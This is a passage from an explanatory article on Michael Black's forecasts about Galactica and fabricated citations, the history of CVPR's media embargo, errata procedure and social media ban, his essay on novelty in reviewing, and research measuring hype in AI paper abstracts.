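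Topaz's team asked publishers to check references automatically at submission and to screen papers already in print. arXiv has introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. ICML loosened its complete 2025 ban on AI use in reviewing, but made reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, with disciplinary action for any content fabricated by a model. CVPR announced that it would strictly enforce a general policy on responsible reviewing for 2026. Automatic checks could remove most nonexistent references with little effort.

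### Why Galactica was not the cause

Meta closed the Galactica demo within days, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks after Galactica's launch. ChatGPT had the same defect. In an early test, all five references it gave on a medical topic had nonexistent titles, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). A later study of references for medical reviews found fabrication rates ranging from 28.6 percent for GPT-4 to 91.4 percent for Google's Bard. Giving models web search, which the Galactica team had left for later, reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

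The steepest rise in fabricated references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Closing the Galactica demo did not prevent it. Some authors may have used the downloadable Galactica models, but the rise would almost certainly have happened even if Meta had never released them. Black deserves credit for describing early how false references would enter the literature, but the later figures cannot show how much harm Galactica itself would have done.

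### New science with AI

Black also said that Galactica would not accelerate science. LeCun replied that "real articles will contain new and interesting science", including some written with Galactica's help.

A rise in the number of papers would not settle this disagreement. Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv authors who cited nonexistent works roughly doubled their output, relative to comparable authors, between the pre-2023 period and 2025. These authors were publishing more, but with references they had not checked.

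The audits of fabricated references are better evidence for LeCun's side, because both teams used language models to produce new findings. Zhao and colleagues used one to clean up badly extracted titles and discard non-academic sources. Topaz's team used one for a first screening of suspect references. Neither team could realistically have checked about 100 million references by hand.

Both teams also checked what the models produced. Zhao and colleagues ran the cleaned titles through the database search again, so the model did not determine whether a work existed. Independent human reviewers checked the results of Topaz's system, which he told 林 was 91 percent accurate. Without such checks, a model's mistake could have led the teams to accuse authors of making up papers that exist.

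In the audits, people posed the questions and the models helped sort the references, which is a modest version of what LeCun described. The audits didn't test how much a model could discover by itself. They also don't refute Black's judgment of Galactica, because sorting references is a much narrower job than writing scientific text.

### Black's remarks since 2022

Black has said little publicly about language models or video generators since his December 2022 thread on scientific writing, and he does not appear to have revised his forecast about Galactica. In "The AI tariff?", a short blog post from April 2025 listed in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *News & Awards*, he questioned whether the societies that develop AI will be the ones that "win" the AI race. His Bluesky posts from that spring are mostly about his group's work, such as DiffLocks, which estimates about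 100,000 strands of a person's hair from a single image.

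## His proposals on publicity, corrections and reviewing

At CVPR 2015, seven years before the Galactica thread, Black proposed a media embargo and a procedure for publishing corrections. He proposed them at the meeting of the PAMI-TC, the IEEE technical committee through which attendees vote on the conference's policies, and attendees approved both.

### The media embargo

Authors must not discuss a submitted paper with the media until CVPR has officially accepted it. A violation "will result in the paper being removed from the conference and proceedings", according to PAMI TC's *List of Approved TC Motions*.

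Under the embargo, a group has to get through peer review before it can seek press attention for a result. Without the embargo, it can announce the result on the day it submits the paper, and the story may have run long before a reviewer finds a fault. CVPR's *Author Guidelines* (2021) set a submission deadline of 18 November 2021 and scheduled decisions for 2 March 2022, about fifteen weeks later.

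The penalty matters only to authors who want a CVPR paper more than the coverage. The conference accepted 25.3 percent of submissions in 2022 (CVPR, 2022), so an author with a weak paper had little to lose by talking to a reporter. The rule does not cover companies that launch a model directly to the public, as Meta did with Galactica.

The committee's list gives no reason for the embargo. Press coverage of image-captioning research in late 2014, about half a year before the vote, may have prompted it, but this is a guess because neither the motion nor the later CVPR rules mention that coverage.

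Later organisers have explained the rule in two different ways. The CVPR 2022 guidelines gave what amounts to an argument against hype: peer review catches mistakes and false claims before the public sees them, which protects the trust that science needs for its funding and independence. The CVPR 2025 program chairs saw the aim as anonymity, meaning that authors should take reasonable care not to reveal who they are to reviewers. They also read the rule narrowly, saying that it covers papers already submitted and forbids discussing the paper but not the technology in it. On that reading, a company could describe a new method to journalists while reviewers were still assessing the paper about it, which may keep the authors anonymous but does little to stop premature claims.

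### Publishing corrections

Black also proposed a procedure for errata, which are short published corrections. Authors who find a mistake in a paper from an earlier CVPR can write it up in the conference's standard format. The program committee reviews the correction or passes it to an errata chair. Accepted errata appear in their own section of the proceedings but are not presented at the conference. Under the motion, the procedure covers only small errors, and fraudulent papers need a formal retraction.

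The list gives no reason for this rule either, but authors gain little by announcing a mistake in their own paper and may embarrass themselves. A reviewed notice gives them a proper place to do it, and because the procedure excludes fraud, an erratum does not suggest misconduct. Black had corrected his own work before, when "Secrets of Optical Flow" showed that his group's earlier baselines were far too weak.

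The procedure does not cover large but honest mistakes. The motion also makes no provision for anyone but a paper's authors to submit a correction, which is a problem when authors and critics disagree. In 2022 ICML gave an outstanding paper award to "Privacy for Free", which claimed that a technique for condensing training data also protected privacy. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and that one assumption in its proof was stronger than the conclusion. A procedure like Black's would have given them no way to publish their criticism as a correction.

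*Position* (2025) proposes a "Refutations and Critiques" track at machine-learning conferences to fill this gap. The paper includes a sample submission, a critique of work that ICLR 2025 had chosen for an oral presentation. Part of the argument for the track relies on anecdote and personal experience, because peer-reviewed evidence about such critiques is scarce.

It is unclear how often CVPR authors have used the errata procedure. Even an approved motion may not be carried out. In 2014 attendees strongly recommended that CVPR publish anonymous reviews of accepted papers, but under the CVPR 2023 policies, reviews would never become public.

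### The social media ban and its repeal

Black's embargo motion referred to "the media", but authors could also reach a large audience by posting on Twitter. In some years CVPR let them post about a preprint as long as they did not mention submitting it to the conference. At CVPR 2021, attendees voted 370 to 83 to limit social media promotion during review, according to *CVPR 2021 Voting Results* (2021) from the Computer Vision Foundation, which co-sponsors the conference. The results do not name a proposer. The CVPR 2022 organisers presented the ban as closing a loophole in the "original press ban principles". This connects the ban to Black's rule but does not show that he supported it.

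Those organisers went slightly further than the motion. They began the silence four weeks before the planned submission deadline, so that authors could not promote a paper just before the ban took effect. It ran from 19 October 2021 to 2 March 2022, when authors received their decisions, and covered 8,161 papers by 23,389 authors. Authors could still post a paper on arXiv, give academic talks and build a project website, provided they did not share the website's address on social media. YouTube videos had to be unlisted, with comments turned off.

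The organisers' main reason was fairness. Groups with many followers can draw attention to a paper under review, and a reviewer who sees the excitement may assume the work is good. The organisers exempted arXiv because its readers are mostly experts, who see the whole paper and can criticise it. They also pointed out that arXiv doesn't show how much attention a paper is getting. Treating arXiv differently is reasonable if the worry is popularity, but it does much less to protect anonymity, because a reviewer can find the authors' names there in seconds.

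The ban was also hard to enforce. It covered only promotion by the authors, so a university press office or a well-connected colleague could post freely. For CVPR 2023, the organisers urged authors to ask such people to hold back and warned them against "behind-the-scenes promotion". This second silence period ran from 14 October 2022 to 27 February 2023. It included the week of Galactica's launch, when a computer vision researcher could have had a paper rejected for promoting it in a tweet, while Meta advertised its model under no such restriction.

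At CVPR 2023, a group of 22 researchers that did not include Black proposed repealing the ban. PAMI TC's *PAMI-TC Meeting Notes* (2023) record their argument that the ban "had good intentions" but that nobody could enforce it fairly. Colleagues at the same institution and influential people outside computer vision could still promote a paper, they argued, so well-known authors got publicity anyway and other authors got none. The repeal passed by 626 votes to 418, according to CVF's *CVPR 2023 Voting Results* (2023).

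Both sides wanted to protect researchers with few followers, and neither published any measurements. Those who wanted repeal exaggerated a little, since arXiv's automatic tweets announced new papers regardless of who wrote them. But they had the better argument about enforcement, because the ban did not cover some of the accounts with the widest reach. More people voted to keep the ban in 2023 (418) than had voted for it in 2021 (370), and total turnout more than doubled, so the votes do not show that the ban's supporters had changed their minds.

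Since CVPR 2024, authors can post about papers under review, but they must not name the conference until its final decisions are out. CVPR's *About Preprints, Anonymity, and Media Promotion* also lets them mention a submission in a confidential job application, though not on a public website. The repeal applied only to the earlier motions on social media, so Black's embargo survived, and the CVPR 2026 rules still include a warning against breaching the "media ban". Oddly, a researcher can now announce an unreviewed paper to 100,000 followers but cannot discuss it with a local newspaper.

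### "Novelty in Science"

The embargo and the errata rule deal with what authors do outside peer review. Black addressed reviewers in a blog essay of 30 January 2022, subtitled "A guide for reviewers", according to the Chinese-language notes in *About Novelty* (2022). CVPR authors had received their reviews six days earlier and had one more day to answer them. Black did not say whether this prompted the essay, but many of his readers would have been writing their replies that weekend.

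In *Novelty in Science*, Black (2022) argued that reviewers regularly mistake complexity, difficulty and technicality for novelty. He suggested that conferences might replace the word "novelty" in their instructions with "beauty". He wrote that a squiggle by Picasso can be as beautiful as an intricate Rembrandt, and that a simple paper can be beautiful in the same way.

His own early research, which he describes at the end of the essay, is a good test case for his distinctions. He connected robust statistics, which limits the damage that a few bad measurements can do, with Markov random fields, models in which each point depends on its neighbours. In optical flow, this led him to replace Horn and Schunck's squared penalty with a milder one. Under the squared penalty, an error of 10 counts 100 times as much as an error of 1, but under one penalty Black used, log(1 + x²/2σ²), it counts just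 under ten times as much when σ is 1.

A reviewer could have objected that this only changes one part of the formula. Black quotes this kind of complaint about changing one term in a "loss", the quantity that a training procedure tries to reduce. He answers that the change is new if nobody had thought of it before. An idea also doesn't have to look difficult. Inexperienced reviewers in particular like to see that authors have suffered for a paper, but he considers reducing an idea to its core one of the most useful things a scientist can do.

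The same reviewer might have called the work obvious, since robust statistics and Markov random fields already existed. Black answers that a good idea often seems obvious once someone has explained it, so reviewers should judge it as if they had not yet heard it. Robust methods are now so common in computer vision that they seem to him "no more novel than breathing air". He also says that novelty can lie outside the technical details, in a new combination, a new use for an old method, or a dataset that makes something possible for the first time.

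Usefulness is the hardest quality to judge. Black accepts that a new idea can be worthless, but he asks reviewers to be careful about writing that nobody needs a method, because they can judge only by the field as it is today. His own example supports this caution. The robust penalty became standard, yet "Secrets" later found that a modern version of Horn and Schunck's method had a lower average error than a modern version of Black's.

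"Secrets" also weakens Black's suggestion that a simple idea is most likely not trivial if it beats the state of the art. In that paper, an old method had improved greatly without any new idea. A better score is therefore weak evidence for an idea unless the authors have tested it separately from their other changes.

The obvious drawback of "beauty" is that people disagree about it. Authors accused of lacking novelty can ask the reviewer to name the earlier work, but they have no comparable reply to a reviewer who finds their paper ugly. Reviewers might also favour the style they learned as students. Black proposed the word tentatively, and most of his practical advice works without it. Without judging a paper's beauty, a reviewer can still ask whether anyone had the idea before and whether the contribution lies outside the technical details.

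In *How should novelty be valued in science?*, published in *eLife*, the biologist Barak Cohen argues for valuing novelty less rather than redefining it. He says scientists already have a strong reason to be original, because the first person to support a hypothesis gets most of the credit. They also need a reason to be right, which comes partly from rivals who check results before building on them. Cohen argues that if funders and journals reward novelty further, scientists will publish too quickly and others will waste time on flawed results. He would instead reward models that make reliable, preferably quantitative, predictions, whether or not they involve anything new.

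Predictive power is easier to check than beauty. However, Cohen was writing about molecular biology, where he thought most models could not make quantitative predictions. Computer vision already ranks methods by how closely their output matches known answers, but a ranking like Middlebury's does not show why a method does well. Cohen's standard would help a reviewer reject a complicated method that predicts badly, but it would undervalue a paper like "Secrets", whose main contribution was an explanation.

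Another option is to take novelty out of the decision. Reviewers at the journal *PLoS One* check only whether a paper is correct and leave its importance for readers to judge later, as CITP's *How to constructively review a research paper* explains. WACV, a conference on applications of computer vision, made a smaller change in 2024, when its attendees approved a motion that bars reviewers from rejecting an applications paper solely because its algorithm isn't new. The motion protects one kind of contribution that Black thought reviewers overlook, though it doesn't mention his essay.

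### Whether hype pays

Black does not mention hype in "Novelty in Science", so linking it to hype is an inference. The best support is his remark that such reviews lead his students to say they should make ideas look more complex. An author who does this overstates the work to two or three reviewers instead of to the public.

CITP, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, traces the demand for novelty to hiring and promotion committees, which reward cleverness. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) argues that the large amount of private money in AI, from investors who expect quick returns, encourages researchers to exaggerate how fast and inventive their work is and to play down problems with safety and reliability. She calls this the "novelty trap", a term from Steve Rayner. One of her examples is Baidu, the Chinese technology company,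 which cheated on the ImageNet benchmark and used the results in its marketing. Such cases show that the temptation exists, but not how common exaggeration is or how often it succeeds.

Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues (2025) interviewed 108 machine-learning researchers for *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The researchers described hype and pressure to publish as challenges in their work. Making videos and posting on social media had become part of how they wrote and communicated. Gallagher and colleagues also identified "writing-to-learn" as a practice, which gives some support to Black's remark in December 2022 that scientists cannot separate writing from doing science. Interviews like these cannot show whether researchers who exaggerate do better than those who don't.

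Jingyi Qiu, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, has tried to measure how far abstracts overstate their findings, as MIDAS's *Measuring AI Hype* describes. She first asked a language model to rate abstracts, but it gave nearly all of them a two or three out of ten. Next she asked for versions of an abstract at graded levels of promotion, but the middle levels came out much like the extremes. Finally, she had the model write as 30 different characters, including a sleep-deprived PhD student and a famous AI researcher.

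To place these characters on a scale, Qiu compared their abstracts with real ones in pairs and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of many comparisons into scores. If text A scores a and text B scores b, the model gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(b − a)) that A is judged more promotional, so a one-point lead means a probability of about 73 percent. Qiu checked the scale against human experts' judgments before applying it to the literature.

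She found that promotional language has risen sharply since 2023, and that the rise correlates with signs that authors used language models to write. Abstracts with high scores got more media attention and more citations, but not better ratings from peer reviewers. This does not prove that the language brought the attention, because authors may write more boldly about important work, which would attract journalists and citations anyway. A high score also does not mean that an abstract's claims are false, since the scale measures only how promotional it sounds.

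If the pattern is causal, it is partly reassuring, because promotional wording does not sway reviewers. But they do not seem to penalize it either, so authors can use it to gain readers without hurting their chances in review. Black's embargo would not change this, because it delays press coverage until a paper is accepted and does not affect how authors describe their results.

The CVPR 2022 guidelines encouraged authors to add a section on limitations, covering the assumptions behind a method and the scope of their claims, for example if they had tested it on only a few datasets. The organisers knew that authors might fear giving reviewers a reason to reject the paper, so they promised to tell reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations.
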